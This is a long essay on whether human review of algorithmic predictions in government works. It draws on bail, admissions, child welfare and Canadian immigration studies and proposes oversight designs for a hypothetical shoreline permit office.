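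Green also argues that oversight rules make bad tools look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, in sentencing. The court relied on judges' freedom to disregard the score, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without it. Green replies that if a score may only support sentences that judges would have imposed anyway, there is no reason to use it.

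Oversight can also shift blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the city's police chief all blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the companies had chosen to use it.

The argument about blame holds even if reviewers are good at their job, but the argument about ability is harder to apply to every agency. Much of the evidence comes from criminal justice and from experiments on members of the public, and Green cites child welfare staff who corrected many of an algorithm's errors. His point about asking people to check a superior machine also fits the shoreline office badly, since its model only predicts what the officials would decide. An official can catch the model's mistakes by deciding each file as she would have without it, and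 she doesn't need to work out how reliable it is. Her review therefore depends on whether she still decides that way once she has seen the score.

### The admissions experiment

The best test of this is a randomised experiment at a highly selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions season. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports that the university had stopped requiring test scores while applications were rising. It began using a model trained on its past admissions decisions to help officers choose which files to read early or more closely. Each applicant got a score from 1 to 10, where 10 marked the tenth of applicants with the highest predicted chance of admission. The score did not automatically admit, reject or route anyone.

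To measure the score's influence, the researchers needed officers to see a better score for some applicants and a worse one for others. Lowering people's scores on purpose would have been unethical, so they built two models in the same way, one trained on one year of decisions and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.87 and 0.88 on past applicants, but they gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants, with an average gap of about two points where they differed. Officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random for each applicant, and didn't know which model had produced it.

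For the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, showing the higher one raised the probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. The researchers conclude that which score officers saw largely did not affect their decisions, and that the true effect is unlikely to exceed about one percentage point.

The university admitted about 4.0% of these applicants when officers saw the lower score and 4.4% when they saw the higher one. Because so few applicants got in, an effect of one percentage point would improve an applicant's chances by a quarter, and the experiment can't rule out an effect of that size.

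The effect of showing officers a higher score did not grow consistently with the gap between the two models' scores, as it should have if officers were following the scores. Where the first model's score was three points higher, officers admitted 5.3% of applicants shown with the higher score and 1.6% of those shown with the lower. (The paper's table puts a minus sign on this difference, but the admission rates beside it show that it is positive.) Where the second model's score was five points higher, officers admitted none of the applicants shown with the higher score and 4.7% of those shown with the lower. It is hard to think of a way of using the scores that would produce both results. There was also no consistent effect among applicants who scored 9 or 10 on at least one model, whose chances of admission were best.

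Every officer saw some score, so the experiment can't show what difference having a score makes. The officers may have ignored the scores, or they may have relied on them while treating a 6 and an 8 as much the same. Admission rates rose steadily with the scores, but that doesn't show the scores were "consequential inputs", as the paper calls them, because a model that predicts admissions decisions would produce the same pattern even if nobody had looked at its scores.

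This is still the closest available evidence to the shoreline office's situation, since the model predicted the institution's own decisions and experienced staff made the final ones. It gives the director some reason to think that an official who sees 0.71 on a file won't decide it very differently from one who sees 0.78. It is weaker evidence about how an official will decide when they know that the computer approves easy files and didn't approve this one.

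### Reviewers who make the result worse

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, got a much less reassuring result. They asked 292 people in Switzerland, more than half of them students at ETH Zurich, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a national maths test. Each participant saw 20 short profiles with facts such as the pupil's favourite subject and the family's social position. Each profile came with an estimate from either a statistical model or another person. One group of 108 had to submit the estimates unchanged, and the other 184 could adjust them.

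People who could adjust the estimates did so 63% of the time and made them slightly worse. Their average error was 18.0 percentile points, compared with 17.4 for the group that couldn't change anything. They also adjusted the least accurate estimates less often, changing 60% of the worst quarter and 64% of the better estimates. When they did change an estimate, they moved it by an average of 11.3 points if the error was small and 9.6 if it was large.

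Automation bias can't be the whole explanation, because participants treated bad estimates from another person in the same way. A more likely explanation is that participants had only the nine facts that the model had. An estimate goes badly wrong when a pupil's result differs from what their profile suggests, and a reviewer who reads the same profile will be misled too. Participants who could adjust the estimates were also less accurate but more confident in their answers (48 out of 100, compared with 41), which is a small example of the false security that Green describes.

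Some professionals do better than these participants, who were amateurs with a few facts and no feedback. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large US mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm estimated the risk that each defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 18% of its recommendations, including about 12% of those to release and more than half of those to detain.

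A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, even if she chooses them well. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed from releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores instead. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done, but the city assigned judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate it from defendants whom lenient judges released.

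On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges could have done better by overriding at random.

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used facts the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address predicted little. After another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges detained more low-risk people for a while, with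 no detectable benefit.

*Man and machine* cautions that the study covers only 62 judges, so the 10% who did better amount to about six people. The review also describes the first randomised field trial of a risk tool in court, covering 1,891 cases. Judges who received recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but made mistakes about as often as judges who received none. The review finds little sign that judges rely too heavily on these tools, and in Virginia the scores' influence on sentences faded over time. In courts, at least, bad overrides seem to be a bigger problem than uncritical acceptance.

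The researchers could grade the judges because the algorithm predicted an event that someone later recorded. The shoreline office can't grade its officials this way. If one official in ten overrides the model well and the others do it badly, the office's records will show only that all ten sometimes disagree with the model.

### Pennsylvania and Kentucky

Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used predictions in the way oversight rules are meant to encourage. When someone reports possible abuse, staff see a score that predicts whether the county will remove the child from home within two years, and then decide whether to investigate. Their decisions produced a smaller racial gap than the algorithm alone would have. Work by De-Arteaga and colleagues, summarised in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, also found that staff were less likely to follow the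 score when the displayed score misestimated the risk, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

Before June 2011, a court officer in Kentucky phoned the judge, described the defendant and the alleged crime, and sometimes mentioned whether a checklist rated the risk as low, moderate or high. A new law then recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, but it didn't change how the checklist worked. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this change in the law to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score.

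For defendants just below the high-risk cut-off, the recommendation alone raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Part of the evidence comes from people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges learned nothing new about them from the checklist, yet lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Even so, most judges went against the recommendation most of the time. The median judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). If judges had always followed the recommendation, the share of these defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points, but it rose by four, from 63% to 67%. Judges were also more likely to override the recommendation with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, which widened the racial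 gap in detention.

So the recommendation moved many decisions in the direction the legislature wanted, but judges could depart from it, and their choices determined who missed out. An agency that looked only at the first effect would consider the policy a success.

### Why the results differ

Reviewers can correct a model only if they have information that it lacks. The admissions officers read recommendation letters, which neither model had. At Georgia State University, where advisers work with an algorithm that flags struggling students, researchers estimated that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on other information. Sele and Chugunova's participants had no extra information, and their changes did slight harm. But extra information isn't enough, since most of the bail judges used it badly.

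Experience alone doesn't explain the difference, because the judges were experienced too. People learn from experience when they find out whether they were right. A bail judge never learns what a detained defendant would have done, so she can go on giving too much weight to out-of-state addresses throughout her career. Shoreline officials likewise never learn whether a dock they refused would have been harmless, so they may be better at spotting dangerous docks than at recognising harmless ones.

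Time probably matters too. Kentucky's judges decided in a few minutes on the phone. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes. A judge can notice a striking fact in that time but can hardly consider whether it predicts anything. None of these studies varied the time per case, so they can't show how much an extra ten minutes would help.

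Institutions also differ in what they ask reviewers to do with a prediction. The university gave its officers a rough score and let them use it as they chose. Kentucky gave its judges a recommended decision and required them to give a reason for departing from it, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. The misdemeanour cases show that a recommendation can change decisions even when it gives the reviewer no new information. The university's experiment might have had a different result if the officers' screens had read "recommend: reject".

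Albright attributes the Kentucky result to judges' concern about blame. If a judge follows a recommendation to release someone who then commits a crime, she can point out that the legislature recommended it. If she released him against a recommendation, the decision is hers alone. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found a similar pattern around competitive partisan elections. Under the public scrutiny of a re-election campaign, judges followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, then went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so following the algorithm more often did not noticeably improve the judges' decisions.

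The shoreline director could create the same pressure without meaning to. Suppose an official approves a dock that the model scored at 0.10, and a boat later hits it. If the first question at the inquiry is why she ignored the model, her colleagues will start refusing low-scoring docks, even ones they think should be approved.

### Hiding the score

The simplest way to stop a score from influencing an official is to hide it from her. Canada's immigration department (IRCC) does this with its fraud-detection tool, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool.

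IRCC's *Tools that protect the security of our immigration system* explains that the tool's output goes to separate risk assessment units, where staff decide whether to make further checks, such as asking a bank whether a statement is genuine. The officer who decides the application sees the result of the check but not the output that may have prompted it, and isn't told that the tool is scanning applications of that type. In its February 2026 briefing for the minister, IRCC describes this two-step process as a guard against officers refusing an application "simply because it was flagged".

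Unlike a score on the screen, this separates evidence about the applicant from the application's resemblance to some fraudulent ones. If the bank replies that a statement is forged, the officer should know. The resemblance is a reason to phone the bank, but a poor reason to refuse a visa after the bank has confirmed the statement.

An officer may still guess that the tool flagged a file. If the tool prompted nine checks in ten, she would learn almost as much from seeing that a file had been checked as from seeing the flag. IRCC says that staff can order the same checks without the tool's information, which makes guessing harder if they do so often. To bring the tool's share down to half in this example, they would need to add 80 other checks for every 100 they make now. IRCC's public descriptions don't give the actual share or say whether anyone has tested if officers treat a checked file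 more harshly. The risk units do see the flags, so the tool's influence may just shift to the choice of whom to check.

The shoreline office could easily copy the design. A low score would prompt a clerk to compare the drawing with the survey map, and the official would see only the measured length. Without the score, though, she would lose a possible warning that she is about to decide differently from most of her colleagues, and consistency is one reason agencies want these models.

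### Recording a judgement first

An office can keep that warning by showing the score only after the official has written down her own decision. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this order with 150 people in Spain, who judged defendants in three criminal cases from witness statements. The researchers used a fake AI system that gave a correct assessment in the first two cases and a wrong one in the third.

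In the third case, where the AI's assessment was wrong, 66% of the people who judged before seeing it got the answer right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. But once the first group saw the assessment and had to confirm or change it, only 43% gave the right answer, which was not clearly better than the 34% among people who had seen it from the start.

Judging first also had a drawback when the AI was right. In the two cases with correct assessments, 63% of the people who saw the AI's assessment first judged both correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged first. A second experiment, with 260 people and clearer evidence, again found that a wrong assessment moved people's judgements towards it. When the witness evidence pointed to innocence and the AI's assessment to guilt, people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100, and people who had seen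 the assessment put it at 28.

The participants were members of the public judging invented cases, so the percentages won't be the same in an agency. Still, the drop from 66% to 43% suggests that the office should keep the official's first decision and not ask her to reconsider it alone. If the model's prediction differs from her decision, a second official could decide the case without knowing which answer was hers and which was the model's.

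The extra time depends on which files officials must decide this way. They already review the 16,000 harder files in full, so writing down a decision first adds no time. If they also reviewed the 24,000 default permits in full, at 25 minutes each, the office would need 10,000 of its 13,500 hours and lose nearly everything it gained from the model. Signing every permit, as the boating club requested, would take only 800 hours, at two minutes each. But in two minutes an official can do little more than read the form that the model has already processed.

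### Reasons, planted errors and time limits

Agencies often make officials explain an override but not an agreement. Allegheny County requires written reasons and a supervisor's approval for some overrides. This may deter careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing the quickest way to finish a file. The shoreline office could ask officials for a sentence either way, naming the fact that decided the case. At two minutes a file, that would take about 530 hours a year. Some officials would soon paste in the same sentence every time, so a supervisor would have to compare a sample with the files. Green lists written reasons among the measures that still need testing.

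The office could test whether officials notice wrong predictions by planting some in their ordinary work. It would choose 100 closed files on whose correct outcome a panel of senior officials agrees, and attach a wrong prediction to each. If officials decided 60 of them correctly, the office could estimate that they catch roughly 50% to 70% of such mistakes. With nine officials, each would see only about 11 planted files, too few to judge anyone individually. The reviews would take about 80 hours, and someone would have to make sure that the office didn't issue a real permit based on a planted file.

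The planted predictions should never go on a live application, for the same reason the admissions researchers wouldn't lower real applicants' scores. The test can't cover mistakes that the panel shares, such as measuring docks from the water's edge.

The director could also limit how many files an official decides in an hour. A limit of one would leave enough time for a phone call or a look at the map, but the nine officials could then handle only 13,500 of the 16,000 files. The other 2,500 applicants would have to wait, or the office would have to hire. A limit also can't make officials use the time well. Its main value is to stop a manager from responding to every backlog by asking for faster reviews, which would make the human check nominal without anyone having chosen that.

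### What an override rate can't show

How often reviewers overrule the computer can't prove whether they exercise their own judgment, though both agencies and regulators treat it as evidence. Agencies usually report the rate to defend their reviewers. Green notes that European and British guidance treats constant agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated.

Suppose two offices each review 1,000 predictions and override 20, or 2%. In the first office, the model is wrong on 22 files. The officials read every file properly, catch 19 of the mistakes and wrongly overturn one correct prediction. The office finishes with four mistakes, three that the officials missed and one that they added.

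In the second office, the model is wrong on 120 files. The officials click "agree" on nearly everything, but they know an inspector will want to see some overrides, so they overturn about one prediction in fifty, more or less at random. This corrects two mistakes and introduces 18 new ones. The office finishes with 136 mistakes, 16 more than if nobody had reviewed anything.

| | First office | Second office |
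|---|---|---|
| Predictions reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong predictions | 22 | 120 |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Mistakes caught | 19 | 2 |
| Mistakes added | 1 | 18 |
| Mistakes left at the end | 4 | 136 |

A higher override rate wouldn't prove anything either, since the mid-Atlantic judges overrode 18% of recommendations and mostly made things worse. If a regulator demanded a minimum rate, the second office could meet it by overturning more files at random.

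Prison officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to assess the risk that inmates will reoffend. In an often-quoted finding, Agudo and colleagues report that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. Officials may be rubber-stamping the ratings, but these figures don't prove it. A group in which 18% reoffend could still be far more dangerous than the other inmates, and an official may have no way to tell which 18% will. Showing that officials defer too much would require cases in which they had good evidence against the rating and accepted it anyway.

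Even careful officials will agree with a decision-prediction model most of the time. To tell the two offices apart, an inspector could order blind reviews of a random sample of all the files. Reviewing only the overrides would miss 118 of the 136 remaining mistakes in the second office, because those are in files where the official agreed with the model.

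## Supervising the system instead of each case: is it still the agency's decision?

An official who signs every default permit has two minutes for each one and little chance of catching a mistake. The shoreline office could instead have its officials supervise the system that decides the 24,000 easy files, without reviewing each file themselves.

Most of this work falls to the director. Before launch she reads and approves the written rules, such as the one that sends every dock near the harbour mouth to an official. She also approves the 0.98 threshold and names someone to answer for the default permits, perhaps herself. Each month she reads the results of the blind reviews, and if officials would have refused too many docks that scored just above the threshold, she raises it. When someone discovers a mistake that affects many files, such as measuring from the water's edge, her staff find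 the affected permits and reopen them. They can do this only if the office has recorded which versions of the model and the rules it used for each file.

The director can also stop the system, but this is hard because all 40,000 applications would go back to the officials. Nine officials working at 25 minutes a file would fall about 150 files behind every week, as they did before the office had a model. If the office had meanwhile cut its staff to five, they would fall more than 400 behind every week, and the director would have a strong reason never to switch the system off. She should settle before launch how the office would cope, for example by keeping a list of retired officials who could come back for a few months.

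### Canada's decision-maker of record

Canada's immigration department (IRCC) has made one person formally responsible for its automatic visitor visa approvals because it wanted a human to be ultimately accountable. According to Nalbandian, visa officers checked each rule that could put an application in Tier 1. A Director General, a senior civil servant, then formally approved the rules and became the decision-maker of record for every eligibility approval that the system issues.

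Officially, then, someone who has never heard of Mei Lin decided her eligibility. By late 2019 the system had approved the eligibility of more than 55,000 applicants, according to *Developing guidance for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (McEvenue and Mann, 2021), a paper by an IRCC policy director and a government lawyer. Reading those files at one minute each would have taken the Director General about 920 hours. In early slides on the pilot in China, the Government of Canada labelled this step "Bulk Approval".

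McEvenue and Mann also report that officers agreed with the system in 99.5% of blind reviews, which implies that officers would have found about 275 of the 55,000 ineligible. The Director General could know that number without knowing who most of those people were, because officers reviewed only a tenth of the files.

The Director General can still learn something about a single file afterwards. Under IRCC's internal playbook on automated decisions, which McEvenue and Mann reprint in part, a tool is not ready for use unless it automatically records the path to each decision. Because IRCC's model is a readable decision tree, the Director General could look up Lin's path and might be able to say that she had visited before, had gone home on time and had triggered none of the officers' warning rules. But if her covering letter mentions a job interview in Toronto, and no rule deals with covering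 letters, the Director General won't know about it unless an officer notices it during the admissibility check.

Senior people have long answered for decisions they didn't make. Since the *Carltona* case in 1943, British courts have accepted that civil servants may decide in a minister's name, because no minister could deal personally with every case. But under that arrangement a civil servant has read the file. Nobody has judged Lin's eligibility, so the Director General's approval of the rules has to take the place of a civil servant's judgement.

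The arrangement also makes the Director General answerable for the decisions that applicants have least reason to challenge. The Director General is the decision-maker of record for the approvals, not for the sorting. Lin won't complain that IRCC found her eligible, but a person in Tier 3 might well complain about being put there. Nalbandian couldn't establish whether the Director General plays any part when an unhappy applicant seeks recourse. According to Law360 Canada, broad court challenges to automation have generally failed, while challenges to flaws in an officer's reasoning have done better.

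### Deciding once for thousands of cases

The best argument for this way of working is that officials still decide, but earlier and for many people at once. IRCC's playbook says that automation "can change the time and place of human intervention" without displacing human judgement. A team that spends three months on the rules for routine docks can consult a surveyor, test its ideas on old files and argue about the results, while the official who opens Ruiz's file does none of this.

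In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) defend automation by comparing it with real officials, as Coglianese had already urged agencies to do. They add that people favour evidence that fits what they already believe and overestimate dangers that have recently been in the news. Referring a case to a committee may not help, because research suggests that groups tend to exaggerate biases their members share. When an agency learns of a problem, it can correct one algorithm more easily than it can retrain hundreds of people.

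Much of their evidence on accuracy comes from models that forecast events. In one study they cite, an algorithm could have helped regulators find up to 600% more violators of water pollution rules. A model that predicts officials' decisions has no comparable advantage, since it can't find a problem that officials routinely miss. But it can remove some of the differences between officials. Suppose eight of the shoreline officials refuse 1% of routine floating docks, while the ninth dislikes them and refuses 5%. On average the officials refuse about 1.4%, so the model scores these docks at about 0.986 and the office approves them all, regardless of which official would have handled the file.

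Coglianese and Lai also argue that automation can make government more accountable, because a machine-learning algorithm works only if someone states its goal with mathematical precision. This argument is less persuasive for a model that predicts decisions. The shoreline model has a precise goal, but that goal is to match the office's old decisions, so the director can't learn from it what counts as unreasonable interference with boats. If the legislature asks what her policy is, she can point to the written rules, the exclusions and the threshold. Beyond those, she can only say that the office does roughly what it used to do.

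### Whether anybody has decided

The US Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2020) note that the usual justification for letting agencies exercise some of that power is that they have expertise and can respond flexibly to a complicated world. They argue that an agency gives up that expertise and flexibility when it hands its work to software it doesn't understand. They ask why a legislature that likes automation shouldn't then hire the software company itself.

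Their main example is Arkansas. Nurses used to visit disabled residents at home to work out how much care they needed, but in 2016 the state replaced the nurses' assessments with an algorithm from a software company. The new system cut an amputee's care because he had "no foot problems". Almost half of the recipients were worse off, and some severely disabled people spent hours alone without food or access to a toilet. In court, officials admitted that they didn't know how the system worked and had often lacked the expertise to detect the errors that the residents' lawyers found.

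The shoreline office would be in a better position, because its own staff built the model and its officials still decide 16,000 files a year. But over time it could end up closer to Arkansas's position. An official who joins after the launch may never decide an ordinary dock application, and so may have little idea what one looks like. McEvenue and Mann call it "essential" for officers to keep deciding some applications by hand, to maintain their skills and stay up to date on fraud. The blind reviews can do this too. If the office sends 2,400 default files a year to its nine officials, each decides about five a week, and the reviews take 1,000 hours a year in total. That should keep the officials familiar with ordinary docks, provided the director doesn't give all the reviews to one person.

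Old policy is harder to change once it is inside a model. Suppose the director wants officials to give more weight to the safety of swimmers. She can send the nine of them a memo, and they can start applying it the next day. But the model has no past decisions made under the new policy to learn from. Coglianese and Lai are right that one algorithm is easier to fix than many people, but only if someone can find the part that needs fixing. IRCC can delete a rule from its decision tree. With a neural network, the shoreline office would have to write a new exclusion, such as sending every dock within 50 metres of a beach to an official, and wait months for new decisions to accumulate.

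Another objection is that a forecast isn't a reason for granting a permit. If Ruiz's neighbour asks why she got one and hears that "officials approve 98% of applications like this", he still doesn't know whether her dock will block his boat. At most, the figure is evidence that an official could have given him a good reason. The office could promise that if anyone challenges a default permit, an official will read the file and write out the reasons. This is fair if the official is free to revoke the permit. But if her job is to defend it, she will write down reasons that nobody relied on when the office granted it.

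Even when an official decides, the applicant may get no real reasons. Cassandra Fultz, an immigration practitioner, told New Canadian Media that she routinely sees refusals stating that an applicant's purpose "is not consistent with a temporary stay", with no discussion of the evidence. This supports the argument that automation should be compared with how officials actually decide. Still, an official who ignores the evidence has done her job badly, and a court can set her decision aside. It is much harder to say who did something wrong when nobody had the job of reading the evidence.

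### An easy approval, a close refusal and something new

How much these objections matter depends on the application. Ruiz's is an easy approval, so the case for supervision is strong. She gets the decision that nearly any official would have made, eleven weeks sooner, and an official can spend the 25 minutes on a file that needs them. Nobody considered her as an individual, but it is hard to see what she lost. The boater who might hit the dock has a real interest in someone reading her file, but inspections and a rule about narrow channels protect him better than an official's two-minute sign-off.

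Officials would probably refuse a dock in the narrow channel that scores 0.40. The playbook's test for automating a step is whether "reasonable minds may differ" about the answer, and here they clearly do. A defender of automation could reply that the outcome already depends on which official gets the file, so a fixed rule would at least be consistent. But an official might notice that the dock would be fine if it were two metres shorter and phone the applicant to suggest it, which a model trained only to predict approval or refusal cannot do.

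If the model were nearly certain of refusal, the case for having a person decide would rest more on fairness. IRCC's playbook allows an automatic refusal when a passport appears in Interpol's database of stolen documents, because that is a fact about the applicant's own passport. It rules out refusing someone because passport fraud is common in her country. McEvenue and Mann explain the difference partly by who bears the risk of a mistake. The department bears it when it approves someone who resembles successful applicants, but the applicant bears it when the department refuses someone who resembles unsuccessful ones. This is a good reason to treat refusals differently, though the playbook acknowledges that Canadians also bear the safety and security risks of mistaken approvals, and that where places are limited, approving one person can leave another without a place.

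The hardest case for supervision is a new kind of application. Suppose people start applying for docks with charging points for electric boats. Until now, the form's box for electrical fittings has always meant a lamp, so the model scores these docks at 0.99. An official who read the words "charging point" might ask how many other people's boats would come to use it and whether they would block the channel while waiting. If 20 such applications arrive in a year and the office reviews a random tenth of its default files, there is a 12% chance that nobody reads any of them.

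If officials reviewed every file, one of them would read each of the 20. But with nine officials, each would see about two, and they might treat them differently without realising that they were seeing something new. A simple safeguard would be a written rule that sends an official any application containing a word that appears in none of the old files. The rule would catch "charging" the first time, but it would miss new activities that people describe in familiar words. For those, the office depends on someone who knows the lake well enough to notice them, the kind of expertise that Calo and Citron fear agencies are giving up.

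### Different jobs for a person

Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without deciding what that person should do. They distinguish nine roles, which the shoreline office might fill as follows.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Who might do it at the shoreline office |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors or bias, and adjust for unusual circumstances | An official with time to read the file and the survey map |
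| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | The director, with enough staff to decide files by hand |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision legitimate | An official who knows the law and can revoke a permit |
| Dignitary | Treat the person affected with respect | An official who takes her call and listens |
| Accountability | Take the blame or the legal liability | The director |
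| Stand-in | Show that the agency has kept a human involved | Anyone whose name appears on the permit |
| Friction | Slow the process down | An official who must act before a permit takes effect |
| Warm body | Keep a job for a human | Anyone who would otherwise lose a post |
| Interface | Help people use the system | A clerk who explains the form |

A person can be right for one of these roles and useless in another. Canada's Director General is well placed to take the blame for a bad rule but can't correct a mistake in Lin's file. A clerk who is good at calming angry applicants may have no power to change anything, so an applicant could leave feeling respected and still have the wrong decision. An official who must read 30 files an hour can't provide much friction, because she has to sign quickly to meet her targets. IRCC's playbook describes a process that gives officers no real chance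 to reflect as a "de facto automated decision-making system, even when officers click the last button".

If a law asks only for human involvement, an agency can comply by filling whichever role takes the least effort, and putting a name on a permit takes almost none. Crootof and colleagues call the underlying mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see that algorithms handle unusual cases badly and people handle them well, so they add a person and expect to get the strengths of both. But the combination creates new problems, such as people's tendency to trust a computer that is usually right. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to say which role they have in mind and then regulate the whole system so that someone can perform it. They use railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as models.

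Supervising the system, as the shoreline office plans to do, provides accountability and fills part of the corrective role, because blind reviews can find a pattern of errors. It does not fill the dignitary or justificatory roles in the default cases. That may not matter to Ruiz, but her neighbour should be able to phone an official who can explain the permit and reopen it.

### Oversight from outside the office

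Green, who doubts that individual reviewers can catch an algorithm's mistakes, would have institutions do more of the oversight. Under his proposal, before using an algorithm, an agency must justify in writing why it suits the decision and produce evidence that people can do the oversight planned for them. The public or its representatives then review the justification, and the agency can't use the algorithm until they approve it.

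Under this scheme the shoreline director would have to publish her tests before launch. If officials had caught only half of the wrong predictions she planted in old files, she couldn't rely on their signatures as a safeguard, and the boating club could say so at a hearing. The burden of proof would fall on the agency, which has the data. But approval before launch can't reveal a problem that develops in the third year, so the office would still need its audits, and probably an expiry date for the approval.

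Democratic review also works less well for people who have no vote. Nalbandian notes that foreigners who want to enter a country can't help make its immigration policy and depend on community groups to speak for them. A Canadian majority might approve a system that was quick for most visitors but slow for Haitians.

Das and colleagues' comparison of IRCC's impact assessment with applicants' Reddit posts provides some evidence that an agency's own oversight can mean very little to applicants. The department had done a good deal by the standards of the assessment form. It rated the system's overall impact as moderate, consulted lawyers, academics and the privacy commissioner's office, and described bias tests, audit trails and logs of every change. But much of this material isn't public, and only nine of the form's 65 questions about risk ask for more than a short answer.

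The applicants asked about other things. One wrote about a friend whom Canada had refused a transit visa for a layover of about four hours on the way to Japan. The friend had declared C$1,500 for his time in Canada, and the refusal letter said that his finances were insufficient for the purpose of his trip. "Is this not enough?" the writer asked. Others wondered whether an American visa would speed up processing, or whether to apply with their children or alone. When the official processing time rose to about 400 days, people compared their own waits to work out what the figure meant for them, and one said he had heard back after 270.

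Das and colleagues describe three gaps between the assessment and these posts. IRCC can inspect the logic of its system, while applicants have to guess at it. IRCC presents its rules as uniform, while applicants believe their treatment depends on their nationality and where they apply. The assessment rates a bad outcome as moderate and reversible, but an applicant whose visa comes late can miss the event they were traveling for, such as a wedding.

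The model isn't to blame for all of this. No IRCC tool can refuse anyone, so an officer refused the man with the layover, and applicants would trade theories even about a system run entirely by people. It is also unclear from the posts how common these experiences are. The comparison does show that an agency can answer every question on its own form without telling applicants what they most want to know. This can cause trouble for the agency too, because if applicants come to believe that owning property is the secret, more of them will stress or exaggerate what they own, and officers will have more claims to check.

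When New Canadian Media asked about the study, IRCC cited its impact assessments, AI strategy and public register of AI systems as evidence of transparency. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), a Dutch study, suggests that registers have limits too. The researchers worked with eight people from a city's staff, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices to map how the city uses Avola, a program that applies written welfare rules to help caseworkers decide who is eligible. Together they identified hazards that the researchers couldn't have found from the city's register alone, including that people might be unable to contest a wrongful decision.

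The study is only suggestive, because it had eight participants and identified hazards that might happen rather than failures anyone had observed. But the shoreline office could do the same exercise in two afternoons with a surveyor, someone from the boating club and an ombudsman, tracing what happens to a file from the day it arrives to the day a neighbour complains. They would probably notice quickly that nobody tells the neighbour about a default permit until the dock is in the water.

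### Loosening review in steps

An agency can move gradually from reviewing every case to sampling a few. For a comparison from medicine, suppose a state lets an AI system prescribe acne creams from a short list. Physicians might approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then check only a weekly sample.

Stages like these limit the damage from early mistakes, but reaching a certain number of patients isn't in itself evidence that the system is safe. If physicians found no mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be about 3%, and after 500 without a mistake, it could be about 0.6%. That rate may be good enough for acne cream, since a patient who gets a rash will usually stop using it and come back. Mistakes in permits can take longer to notice, since a badly placed dock may do no visible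 harm until someone hits it two summers later.

Before letting any default take effect, an agency should require a test in which officials decide files without seeing the model's prediction, instead of counting how often they sign what it predicts. For the hypothetical agency with 100,000 applications, default approval stops being worthwhile once 2% of the approvals are wrong. That agency could have officials decide 1,000 files that the model would have approved, and go ahead only if they refuse 12 or fewer. If the true rate of wrong defaults were 2%, the agency would pass this test only about 4% of the time. If it were 0.7%, as the model predicts, the agency would pass about 97% of the time. The agency should set the limit of 12 in advance, because a manager who has already announced a launch date might explain away a thirteenth refusal.

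In a second stage, the shoreline office could issue default permits that take effect after 14 days and have an official read each file in the meantime. Ruiz would wait two weeks instead of eleven, and the office could withdraw a bad permit before anyone bought timber. This stage would also show whether applicants fill in the form differently once they know that software reads it, and whether staff manage to withdraw bad permits in time, which tests on old files can't show. It should last at least a year, because people may propose different docks in March than in October. If the error rate stays low in every season and the withdrawals work, officials can start reading only a sample of the files.

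The agency also needs rules for moving back to closer human review. It should repeat the blind test for each new version of the model, at least on the files that the new version would approve and the old one wouldn't. If the law changes, officials should decide the affected files themselves until there is evidence of how they decide under the new rules. A bad month of blind reviews might be chance, so the director could double the sample before she stops anything.

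Some files should stay in the first stage, where staff read every application, because a test can miss rare but serious errors. If one in 10,000 permits issued by default would allow a dock that sinks a boat, a test on 1,000 files has about a 90% chance of including no such permit. The office therefore can't stop reading applications from the harbour mouth just because a test found no errors.
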